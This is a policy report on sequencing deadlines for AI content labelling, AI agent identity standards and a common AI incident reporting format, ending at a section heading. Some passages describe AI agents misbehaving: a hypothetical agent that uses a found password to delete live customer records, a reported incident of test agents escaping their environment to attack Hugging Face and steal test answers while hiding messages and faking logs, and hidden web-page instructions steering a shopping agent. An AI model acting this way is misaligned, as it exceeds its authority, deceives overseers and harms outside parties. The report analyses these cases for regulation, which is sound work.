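Losses at each stage compound. Suppose generators mark 95% of AI-made images, editing software keeps the mark in 90% of those, platforms keep it in 60% of the marked images they receive, and they display a label on 50% of the images that still have it. Viewers would then see a label on about 26% of AI-made images (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50). These numbers are invented, but the combined rate for the two platform stages is 30%, close to Indicator's 33%.

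| Improvement | Share that reaches viewers with a label |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Generators mark 100% | 27% |
| Editing software keeps 100% | 29% |
| Platforms keep 95% | 41% |
| Platforms display 95% of what they keep | 49% |
| Platforms keep 95% and display 95% | 77% |

Once generators mark nearly all images, stricter rules for them achieve very little. The duty to mark still matters, because platforms can't display marks that don't exist. If generators marked 40% of images, only 32% would end up with a visible label, even if platforms kept and displayed 95% of the marks.

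Platforms could use watermarks to recover some of the records that they would otherwise lose. Recovering half of them would raise the share kept from 60% to 80%, and the share reaching viewers from 26% to 34%. Platforms would need access to the generators' detectors to do this, so the February 2027 date is more important than it looks.

### Testing products and testing the chain

C2PA has its own testing regime, the *conformance programme*. A company that wants its product to write trusted records applies to the programme and shows that the product follows the specification and protects its signing key. C2PA adds approved products to a public list, and they can then get certificates from the authorities on its *trust list*. Anyone can create a key and sign a record with it, but software that checks the trust list can tell such a record from one made by an approved product.

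The system resembles the one browsers use for websites. It can't show whether a picture is misleading, because an approved camera can take a validly signed photograph of a staged scene.

The programme also checks products one at a time, with no equivalent of the round-trip tests that securities firms ran before moving to next-day settlement. It can therefore miss faults like the one at Pinterest, which recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's.

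C2PA could add a testing window in which generators supply marked files, platforms put them through their normal upload process, and everyone publishes which marks survive. Testing ten files for each pairing of ten generators and ten platforms would take 1,000 uploads. Indicator managed 516 posts in three weeks, so a group of large companies could easily run this test several times a year.

### How California, China and India set their dates

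| Jurisdiction | Generators | Platforms | Cameras and other recording devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | No date under Article 50 | No date |
| California | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, for new devices |
| China | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | No date |
| India | 20 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | No date |

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, covers image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detector. The law was due to start in January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August, the day the EU's duties began.

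AB 853 also extended the duties to platforms and device makers. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for standard provenance data, tell users when it shows that content came from AI or a recording device, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. A year later, makers of cameras and phones will have to let users record provenance data on new devices.

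China published its labelling rules in March 2025, almost six months before they took effect. Generators add visible labels to content that might mislead people and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Platforms then check the metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other signs of AI. Platforms can therefore label AI content even when the hidden label is missing, but they can also wrongly label a genuine video as suspected AI content.

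India published its final rules on 10 February 2026 and began enforcing them ten days later. Services that generate content have to label it visibly and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism. Large social platforms have to ask uploaders whether a post is AI-generated, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if it is. A draft had been public since October 2025, but ten days is too short to fix problems that a final text reveals.

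A company could use much of the same software in all four places. A C2PA record combined with a watermark and a free detector could meet the main technical requirements for images, audio and video in both the EU and California. The combination would need to be designed for California, where the disclosure has to include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The EU code makes the names optional, so a record with only the EU minimum would fall short in California. The same record would probably also serve as India's provenance mechanism.

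Labelling content for China takes separate work because the country's mandatory national standard defines its own metadata fields. A file can hold both kinds of metadata, but the generator has to write both and a platform has to identify which to read.

The laws differ more on visible labels. China and India require the generator to add them, California lets the user choose, and the EU requires them from whoever publishes a deepfake. Bontcheva and colleagues specify an icon with the capital letters "AI", which people must be able to notice without clicking. China's standard requires Chinese wording and sets the minimum text size on a picture at 5% of the picture's shorter side. The laws also differ on written text. The EU wants an invisible watermark in it, China wants a visible label on it, and California's SB 942 doesn't cover it.

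### Bad actors and unlabelled content

The most common objection to labels is that the people who do the most harm can avoid or remove them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, and that this would require records on genuine content too. Very few genuine photographs have such records today.

Labels may also give viewers too much confidence in unlabelled posts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and 26% of those 200 reach viewers with a label. A viewer who takes a missing label as proof that a post is real will be wrong about 16% of the time. If 77% of the AI-made posts had a label, the error rate would fall to about 5%. The assumption would be safer on average, but the unlabelled AI-made posts would include most of the deliberate fakes.

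Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and take real footage for fake. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but didn't identify which ones. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that such a claim can cast doubt on genuine recordings. Labelling AI-made content doesn't help someone who filmed a real event show that the recording is genuine.

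Labels have a more modest purpose than catching criminals. Many people who share AI-made pictures don't know where they came from or aren't trying to hide it, and a label helps everyone who sees the picture next. Labels also make casual deception harder, because a prankster who uses a popular generator has to find a way to remove two marks. A signed record from the camera can help show that footage is genuine. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and California's 2028 deadline should make it much more common.

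That reply is convincing for disclosure but not for fraud. Banks, courts and newsrooms will still need other evidence, and platforms should never present an unlabelled post as verified. A neutral notice such as "no provenance information" would be accurate, but it would appear on most posts and readers would soon stop noticing it.

### Which party should start first

Large platforms should get the earliest deadline, but only for the duty not to delete provenance records. They don't need to wait for others, because generators have already applied billions of machine-readable marks, according to Indicator. Only a few companies have to act. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, already write or read C2PA records, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*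 (2026). Keeping the records is also unlikely to drive users away, since they won't see any change.

Platforms have a good reason to remove some metadata, such as where somebody took a photograph. They can delete that and keep the metadata about how the file was made, although their engineers will need time to separate the two safely.

Generators should come next, adding signed records first and text watermarks later. Platforms should then have to display labels from a common date, because a platform that did so before its competitors might lose viewers to them. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. Camera makers can come last, since they need time to design new hardware and their records are of little use until platforms keep them.

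The EU did almost the reverse. It set two dates for generators, but its code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the marks. Revising the code can't easily make that a duty, because the European Commission says the code imposes no obligations beyond the AI Act. The EU would need another law or would have to persuade the platforms to act voluntarily. California may help somewhat, because the largest platforms must stop stripping records there by 1 January 2027 and could use the same software in Europe.

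## How could AI agents get a common form of identity?

A shop has to check an AI agent's identity while the agent waits, whereas a platform can check a video's provenance record at any time. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a coffee machine by Friday for no more than $200. The agent finds one for $180 and asks a shop to accept the order. The shop needs to know which software is acting, whom it is acting for, what it is authorized to do, and who is responsible for errors.

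Agents already shop on a large scale. Birch reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's agent Muse in 40 days. Shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200. But in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, says shops still have no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind such a purchase.

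No single technology answers all four of the shop's questions:

| Question | What could answer it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting? | A signature on the request | Draft standard, already in use |
| For whom? | A credential that names both the customer and the agent | General standards exist, but the versions for agents are drafts |
| With what authority? | A signed permission with limits | Several payment schemes, none universal |
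| Who answers for errors? | Contracts and law, with the other records as evidence | No common rule |

### How a shop checks a signed request

Most programs that visit websites identify themselves with a line of text, which any other program can copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that aims to replace this with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's draft method, which works as follows:

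1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request, it includes that address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times at which the signature starts and expires. It signs these details and the shop's domain name with the private key.
3. The shop downloads the operator's public keys, or uses a recent copy, and picks the one that matches the fingerprint.
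4. The shop uses that key to check the signature and makes sure it hasn't expired.

The result can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" covers cases such as an operator's website being down, and the draft advises shops to treat these as neither a pass nor a failure.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether a customer authorised the order. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address, much as expelled telephone companies can register under new names.

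The minimum signature is too weak for a purchase because it covers the shop's name but not the contents of the request. Someone who obtained a signed request to view the coffee machine could attach the same signature to an order for ten of them. This would work until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent that is buying something should therefore also sign the type of request, the page address and a hash of the order. The draft allows this but doesn't require it. The shop can also ask the agent to sign a number that works only once.

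Stolen keys are harder to deal with. The operator can remove a stolen key from its website, but a shop that has saved a copy may accept the key until that copy expires, which can take up to a day in one of the draft's examples. The draft offers no faster way to cancel a key.

### How a customer gives an agent permission

The operator's signature doesn't show that any customer wanted a coffee machine. South's white paper, as described in Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), proposes giving the agent its own credential for acting on the customer's behalf instead of letting it log in as the customer.

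One way to do this is with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The customer logs in to a service the shop trusts, such as a bank, and approves what the agent wants to do. The bank then issues a *token*, a short-lived signed message that names the customer, the agent, the shop and the permitted action. The shop checks the bank's signature and refuses the order if the token has expired or names another agent. *AI-Auth* (2026), a separate IETF draft, also relies on existing standards such as OAuth and would record in audit trails which user an agent was acting for.

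The permission has to be precise, because a token that allowed "purchases" in general would let the agent order ten coffee machines. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed *mandates* to avoid this. A customer who is present approves the exact items and price, while one who won't be present signs the conditions in advance, here one coffee machine for at most $200 by Friday. The shop can check the $180 order against these conditions and keep the mandate as evidence.

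But a valid mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity check shows a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might steer the agent to a worthless machine that costs $199. The order would pass both checks because the signature would be genuine and the price within the $200 limit. The mandate would limit the customer's loss but not prevent it.

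The records can still help settle who is responsible. If the agent paid $250, somebody failed to check the limit. If it paid $180 for a machine with the wrong plug, every check worked, and the dispute is probably between the customer and the agent's developer. A contract or law has to specify which of them pays, just as card networks' rules determine whether a bank or a shop pays for counterfeit fraud.

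Someone also has to be able to find whoever is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) uses the term *identity binding* for linking an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

### Identifying a service or a single session

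A Web Bot Auth signature identifies a service, which may run millions of agents at once. If an attacker takes over one of them, a shop with no other information has to either block the whole service or let the hijacked agent continue. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747.

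The ID would contain an identifier and attributes such as the system's safety documentation, past incidents and links to related instances. The links are useful when one agent creates others. In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly on different companies' systems, to make scam calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone service an ID linked to the original agent, so investigators can trace all the calls to the same user.

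The boundary between instances isn't always clear. If a user closes a session and later reopens it, Chan, Kolt and colleagues would keep the same ID, because any earlier incidents are still relevant. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues the conversation from both, they would give each branch its own ID and link both to the original. A user could avoid the link by copying the conversation into a new session. To catch this, the company might have to compare the contents of a user's sessions, which is a serious intrusion for a modest benefit.

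The attributes are only as reliable as whoever vouches for them. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A safety certificate for agents could fail in the same way if developers can choose the most lenient certifier.

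### What was final in late 2026

OAuth and the general method for signing web requests are finished IETF standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are still drafts. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. It did not publish its first official draft of the signing method until 1 September.

The working group's remit is also narrow. It covers agents that visit websites on people's behalf, but not how to check who those people are. The IETF proposal to form the group described agent uses as "more uncertain and complex" and left most of them out. Other groups are now taking up the missing parts. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an exploratory session on tracing delegation at the IETF's November meeting.

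NIST, the US standards agency, has asked questions about agent identity but has not yet published a standard for it. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on using existing standards for agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that one aim is to trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the permission. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses, which shows wide interest but also gives NIST a lot to reconcile.

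Companies have started using forms of agent identity without waiting for final standards. The online guide *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and the hosting company Vercel can check these signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out* (2026), a software vendor's article, describes two more schemes from September 2026: Mastercard's Agent Connect and a "Know Your Agent" framework from Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant.

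Most web requests still carry no signature, according to Meunier and Major. They add that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine, so a shop can't use it to recognise agents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts the share of requests that come from machines at 57.4%, but this includes search engines and other ordinary bots.

### Is it time for a common date?

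A standard is ready for a deadline when firms can implement it once and expect it to keep working. Its text should be final, and software from different companies should have worked together in tests. Shops also need a quick way to learn when an operator has withdrawn a key or a customer has withdrawn permission.

The signing draft does not yet meet these conditions. An earlier version had agents send the address of their keys as plain text. The current version requires a structured list, but some agents still send the old form. A deadline based on the earlier version would have made many firms do the work twice.

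Still, an early date could prevent the patchwork of separate systems that South warned about. If ten agent developers each had their own identity scheme and 1,000 shops wanted to accept all of them, the shops would have to build 10,000 connections. With a shared scheme, each of the 1,010 firms would build only one. An early date could also push standards bodies to finish, but the EU tried this with its rules for high-risk AI and had to postpone them when the standards weren't ready. If the date did hold, the industry might be locked into a weak design.

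The alternative is to let the schemes compete and connect them later, which may be less wasteful than it sounds. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less duplication at two of the main standards bodies than their many AI projects might suggest, because groups with similar names often work on different problems. A network such as Cloudflare can also check several kinds of signature and pass the result to the shop in one format, although the shop then has to trust the network.

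Permissions from different schemes are harder to connect later, because a converter can't supply a $200 limit that the original scheme never recorded. Developers should therefore agree early to record the customer, the agent, the permitted action, its limits and its expiry date, though they can keep competing over the format.

Waiting could also make it harder to get agents to identify themselves. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggested in 2025 that websites could attract agents to separate *agent channels* by offering simpler pages and higher usage limits. They warned that this might be urgent, because agents could soon learn to use websites designed for people. Agents gain less from identifying themselves as they get better at using those websites.

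### A possible sequence

These considerations favour a common date for each stage, with the last date set only after the specifications are final:

| Stage | What starts | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Large developers sign their agents' requests, and shops check them but refuse nobody | IETF approval of the signing standard |
| Permission | Agents record the customer's permission and send it with each order | Agreement on the facts to record |
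| Requirement | Banks and shops require both for high-risk transactions | Final specifications and successful tests between firms |

The first stage doesn't require everyone to switch at once, because a website that doesn't understand the signature can ignore it. Meanwhile, shops can keep their existing ways of recognising bots and measure how many orders from known agents arrive with a valid signature.

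The second stage needs a testing period in which developers, shops and payment companies try both ordinary purchases and orders that should fail. Examples of the latter are a $250 order under a $200 limit and an order placed after the permission has expired or the customer has cancelled it. They should also check that when one agent passes the task to another, the second never receives more authority than the first had.

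For the third stage, firms could have 15 months after both specifications are final, the same time American securities firms had to adopt next-day settlement. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest targeting services with a large effect on the world, such as big financial transactions and contact with people, and leaving other services open to AI systems without IDs. An agent might then need both a signature and a permission before sending $5,000 to a new recipient, but neither before comparing coffee machines.

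A shop can't refuse an unidentified agent that it mistakes for a person, but it can ask the customer to confirm any high-risk transaction on a device that the agent doesn't control. An agent with a valid signature and permission could skip this step. Honest developers would then have a reason to identify their agents, because their customers would face fewer interruptions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system could present an ID to bypass CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to block bots.

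### Privacy, gatekeepers and small developers

Agent IDs could make people easier to track. If a personal assistant used the same ID everywhere, shops could combine their records of what it bought, much as advertisers follow people with cookies. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also warn that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. An agent could instead use a new ID for each purchase, while an intermediary held the information needed to resolve a dispute.

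*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that could make browsing even more private. An organisation called an *anchor* checks an agent's operator and issues an endorsement. The agent then proves to a website that it has a valid endorsement and hasn't already used it there during the current period. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing else. In return, the website issues a credential that works for a limited number of requests. The website can enforce the limit, but it can't use the credential to tell which operator sent a request or to link two visits.

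That anonymity prevents a website from blocking one badly behaved operator or auditing what it did. An operator may also be able to collect several credentials if registration is cheap. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the design has not had significant security analysis. The design looks suitable for limiting how many pages an agent reads, but not for a $5,000 transfer, where somebody must be able to find the responsible party.

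Another objection is that identity systems give power to whoever decides which agents are acceptable. The signing draft allows anyone to publish a key without permission, and the working group is chartered to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". But few shops will want to judge thousands of agents themselves, so many will rely on a list from a payment company or a network such as Cloudflare, and these firms may have their own commercial interests. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which sells bot controls to websites, and Major works for Google, which makes agents.

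An open signing standard reduces this power somewhat, because a shop can switch to another list without asking agent developers to change their software. Rescorla and Barnes also describe a system with several independent anchors, each with published admission rules, like the one for website certificates. But a developer whose agents can't use the main card networks will still struggle to sell a shopping agent. Technical standards can't guarantee that those networks will give reasons for a refusal or offer a quick independent review, so the networks should be required to do both, as browser makers should for certificate authorities.

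The third worry is that people who build or run their own agents could lose access to services, or have to use a large company's agent instead. Signing needn't be expensive, since it requires little more than a website and a small file of keys. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates automatically. Vetting could be a bigger barrier. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 payment as a possible condition for a credential, which is trivial for a company but may deter a hobbyist, especially if several anchors charge it.

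Permissions from a customer's bank could reduce the need to vet an agent's developer. If the bank confirms that the customer approved a purchase of up to $200, the shop has less reason to care whether a large company or a hobbyist built the agent. A general exemption for small developers would be riskier, as the exemption for small telephone carriers was.

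## What would it take to report AI incidents in one format?

Several governments require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents. But each set of rules has its own trigger, deadline and form, so an event can require several different reports or none.

### One event under four sets of rules

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to tidy up a copy of its customer database. The agent finds a password, moves to the live database and deletes 40,000 customer records. Nobody is injured, and restoring the records costs $2 million. The agent's developer, a large company that built the agent on its own model, learns of the deletion at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027.

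The table applies the rules to this event. The state columns follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | August 2025 for the legal duty behind the code |
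| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | The same, in the same words | "Serious incident" with a high-risk system | "Serious incident" with one of the most capable models |
| Does this event count? | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the system is high-risk, and then arguably | Arguably |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
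| Deadline here, if it counts | 19 January | 9 a.m. on 7 January | None yet | 9 or 19 January |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | A European Commission template | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response and cause |

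Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm. They cover death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and a catastrophe that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The retailer's loss is one five-hundredth of that sum. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that simply used a password it found probably doesn't qualify.

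The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Losing 40,000 personal records might count as either, though lawyers could argue about whether data is property. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, whose rules the EU has postponed. The separate duties for general-purpose models, including reporting, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

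The recipient of a report can also depend on whose model the product uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. If the retailer's agent ran on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise it instead.

All four sets of rules let a developer add information later, but only the EU code sets a timetable. It requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the EU's template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, an authority could count three reports about one event as three events.

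### The same event, reportable in Europe but not in California

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A California official told legislators on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53, according to Mission Local. Yet *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the EU's law. OpenAI disclosed it to both the EU's AI Office and the public.

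Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against the American definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside the test. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to finish the task. The hardest requirement to meet seemed to be showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

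Some of the missing evidence appeared only in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Their report makes deception much easier to argue, but the question about catastrophe remains open. An official who had to classify the event on 10 August did not have that report. Arnold and Llerena object in particular that, under these laws, a developer may need an investigation to find out whether it has to file the incident report that would prompt one.

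As with bank addresses, a converter would not have helped. Software can't determine whether California's definition applies, and it has nothing to translate if the developer never files a report.

The American threshold was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly (2025) records that legislators had narrowed several of SB 53's definitions in response to opponents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted a tougher law by September 2026. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

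The number of reports developers have filed under SB 53 is not public. The law keeps individual reports confidential, and California's first summary is due from January 2027. New York's is due a year later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected. The reports the Commission had already received evidently did not settle either question.

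### What the existing formats have in common

The OECD's framework of February 2025 is the most obvious starting point for a common format. Its 29 criteria cover basic facts about the incident, the harm, the people and industry affected, the data, the model and the system's task. But only seven are mandatory, so two reports that follow the framework might both cover only those seven. The European Commission said it was seeking alignment with the framework when it published a draft template for Article 73 in September 2025. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the accompanying guidance left out general-purpose models, which are the most likely to be behind an incident like OpenAI's.

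American states have converged on similar reporting rules without using the OECD's list. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's law both use California's definition of an incident. New York also copied the four items California requires in a report, so one report could satisfy both states if the developer met New York's shorter deadline. But four items are too few to learn much from, because they don't include the model's name, the cause, the cost or what the developer did next.

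The differences are larger outside the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States and elsewhere. It found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. A common form could let a developer describe an event once and send the description to every authority that requires it, although the rules themselves would still differ.

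Software can easily do some of that work, such as copying the start date from an EU report into California's date field and the account of events into California's short description. Filling in an EU report from a Californian one is harder because the Californian report has no end date or cause to copy. Software can't copy the label "serious incident" in either direction.

A common form should therefore ask for facts before labels. In the retailer's case, it would record no deaths or injuries, a $2 million loss and 40,000 deleted records. The developer would also state whether the agent left its authorised environment, whether it hid anything, and whether the event happened during a test, and could answer "unknown" to any of these. Software could use these facts to rule out the three harm-based categories in California and New York and send the deception question to a lawyer. Old reports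 would still be usable if a law changed its threshold. For example, somebody could count how many past events would have qualified if the damage threshold were $1 million instead of $1 billion.

### FIRE and the delayed American cyber rule

Financial regulators have already tried to agree on a form without first agreeing on definitions. A bank operating in 20 countries may have to report one computer failure to 20 authorities, each with its own form, while its staff are still trying to fix it. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from large economies, proposed a common form in April 2023. It worked with financial firms on the design, consulted publicly on a draft in October 2024, and published the final Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE, in April 2025.

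FIRE covers cyberattacks and other operational failures. A firm can send an initial report with what it knows so far, add to it in an intermediate report, and explain the cause in a final one. Many items are optional. A machine-readable version lets firms build the form into their software. FIRE does not specify which incidents a firm must report or how quickly, so an authority can adopt the form without changing its law.

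That flexibility made agreement easier, but it also means nobody has to use FIRE. British regulators said in December 2024 that they had taken FIRE into account in their own incident reporting proposals. The EU's reporting rules for financial firms took effect in January 2025, three months before FIRE was final, so European banks had already prepared for different templates. Those templates overlap with FIRE, but firms might have had less work if FIRE had been finished earlier.

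The European Commission's draft guidance offers a simpler way to reduce duplicate reports about AI in finance. According to Mondaq, a financial firm that already reports computer incidents under the financial rules would have to file another report under the AI Act only if the incident affects fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would. An ordinary outage would need only the report under the financial rules.

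The United States tried to settle much more at once with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. In April 2024, the country's cybersecurity agency proposed a rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations and require them to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. Industry groups objected that it covered too many organisations and repeated other requirements. The agency missed the law's October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

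The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CIRCIA creates a legal duty and FIRE is only a form. But the comparison does support agreeing on a form for AI incidents first. Legislators in California, New York and the EU could argue about thresholds for years, and a common form would be useful whatever they decided.

### An illustrative 18-month schedule

FIRE took two years from proposal to publication. An AI format could be faster because the OECD has already drafted the criteria, although 18 months would still be ambitious. The schedule below and all its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that ten developers and four authorities take part: the EU's AI Office and the offices that receive reports in California, New York and Illinois. Like the playbook for next-day settlement, it pairs each step with a condition for starting the next.

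| Months | Step | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Publish the fields and their definitions | Every item that the four authorities require has a field, and the initial report has no more than 12 mandatory fields |
| 4–7 | Try the form on 100 past incidents | Reporters can complete at least 95% of the mandatory fields |
| 8–13 | File in the old and new formats in parallel | At least eight of the ten developers take part, and at least 38 of 40 practice reports contain everything the old forms require |
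| 14–15 | Measure agreement between reporters on 100 new cases | Reporters agree on at least 95% of dates and counts, and score at least 0.7 on severity after a correction for chance |
| 16 | Make the go/no-go decision | The earlier conditions hold, and at least three of the four authorities can accept the new form |
| 17 | Train staff and fix remaining faults | All participating developers have sent a test report successfully |
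| 18 | Cut over to the new form | Authorities return fewer than one report in ten for missing information over the next three months; otherwise they reopen the old forms |

The limit of 12 mandatory fields is meant to let a developer file a report while still dealing with the incident. In the retailer's case, an initial report could give the date of discovery, the model, the environment the agent left, the number of records and whether the harm was continuing. The cause could wait for the final report. To prevent double counting, each report would have a field for its stage, and all reports on the same incident would share one number.

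Past incidents are useful for a trial because people already know what happened. Public databases hold well over a thousand, but most entries come from news coverage and lack technical details. A useful field, such as the model's version, may be left blank only because the news coverage didn't mention it. Developers should therefore supply some of the 100 cases from their own records, with names removed.

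Parallel filing cannot rely on real events alone, because six months might pass without one that meets the current state definitions. Each of the ten developers would also report two invented incidents each quarter, which gives the 40 practice reports. Some should be deliberately awkward, such as an incident involving an agent that runs on one company's model inside another company's product. Both companies might report it, and the authority should be able to tell that the two reports concern one event.

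Measuring agreement shows whether two people mean the same thing by the same word. Suppose two reporters read 100 cases, each calls 20 of them "severe", and they give the same answer in 86. That sounds good. But if each had picked 20 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

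(0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

The reporters would have to agree on more than 90 of the 100 cases to reach 0.7. The margin of error with 100 cases is about 0.2 either way, so a score close to 0.7 would require a larger sample. If severity clearly failed, the organisers could drop the label, keep the underlying facts, such as the number of people hurt and the cost, and go ahead with everything else.

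The go/no-go decision requires only three of the four authorities because incident reporting still works when one participant is missing. Software could produce the fourth authority's old form from the new one if the new form included all the information required for the old one. The OECD or another neutral body could run the trial and publish the results, but each authority would have to decide for itself whether to accept the form.

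Their powers to do so differ. New York's law lets its office add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident. SB 53 lists four items and appears to give California's emergency office no general power to require more, so the extra fields might have to be optional there until legislators changed the law. Both states can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or even guidance document in place of compliance with their own reporting rules, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. A suitable federal document could give developers one set of reporting requirements for both states, though they would still have to send New York a copy of each report, and EU requirements would not change.

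If the schedule started in January 2027, the cutover would come in June 2028. Article 73 would begin to apply to hiring, credit and similar systems in December 2027, during parallel filing. Providers of those systems could file their first required reports in both formats while the organisers could still correct the new one.

### Lawsuits, secrets and the case for candour

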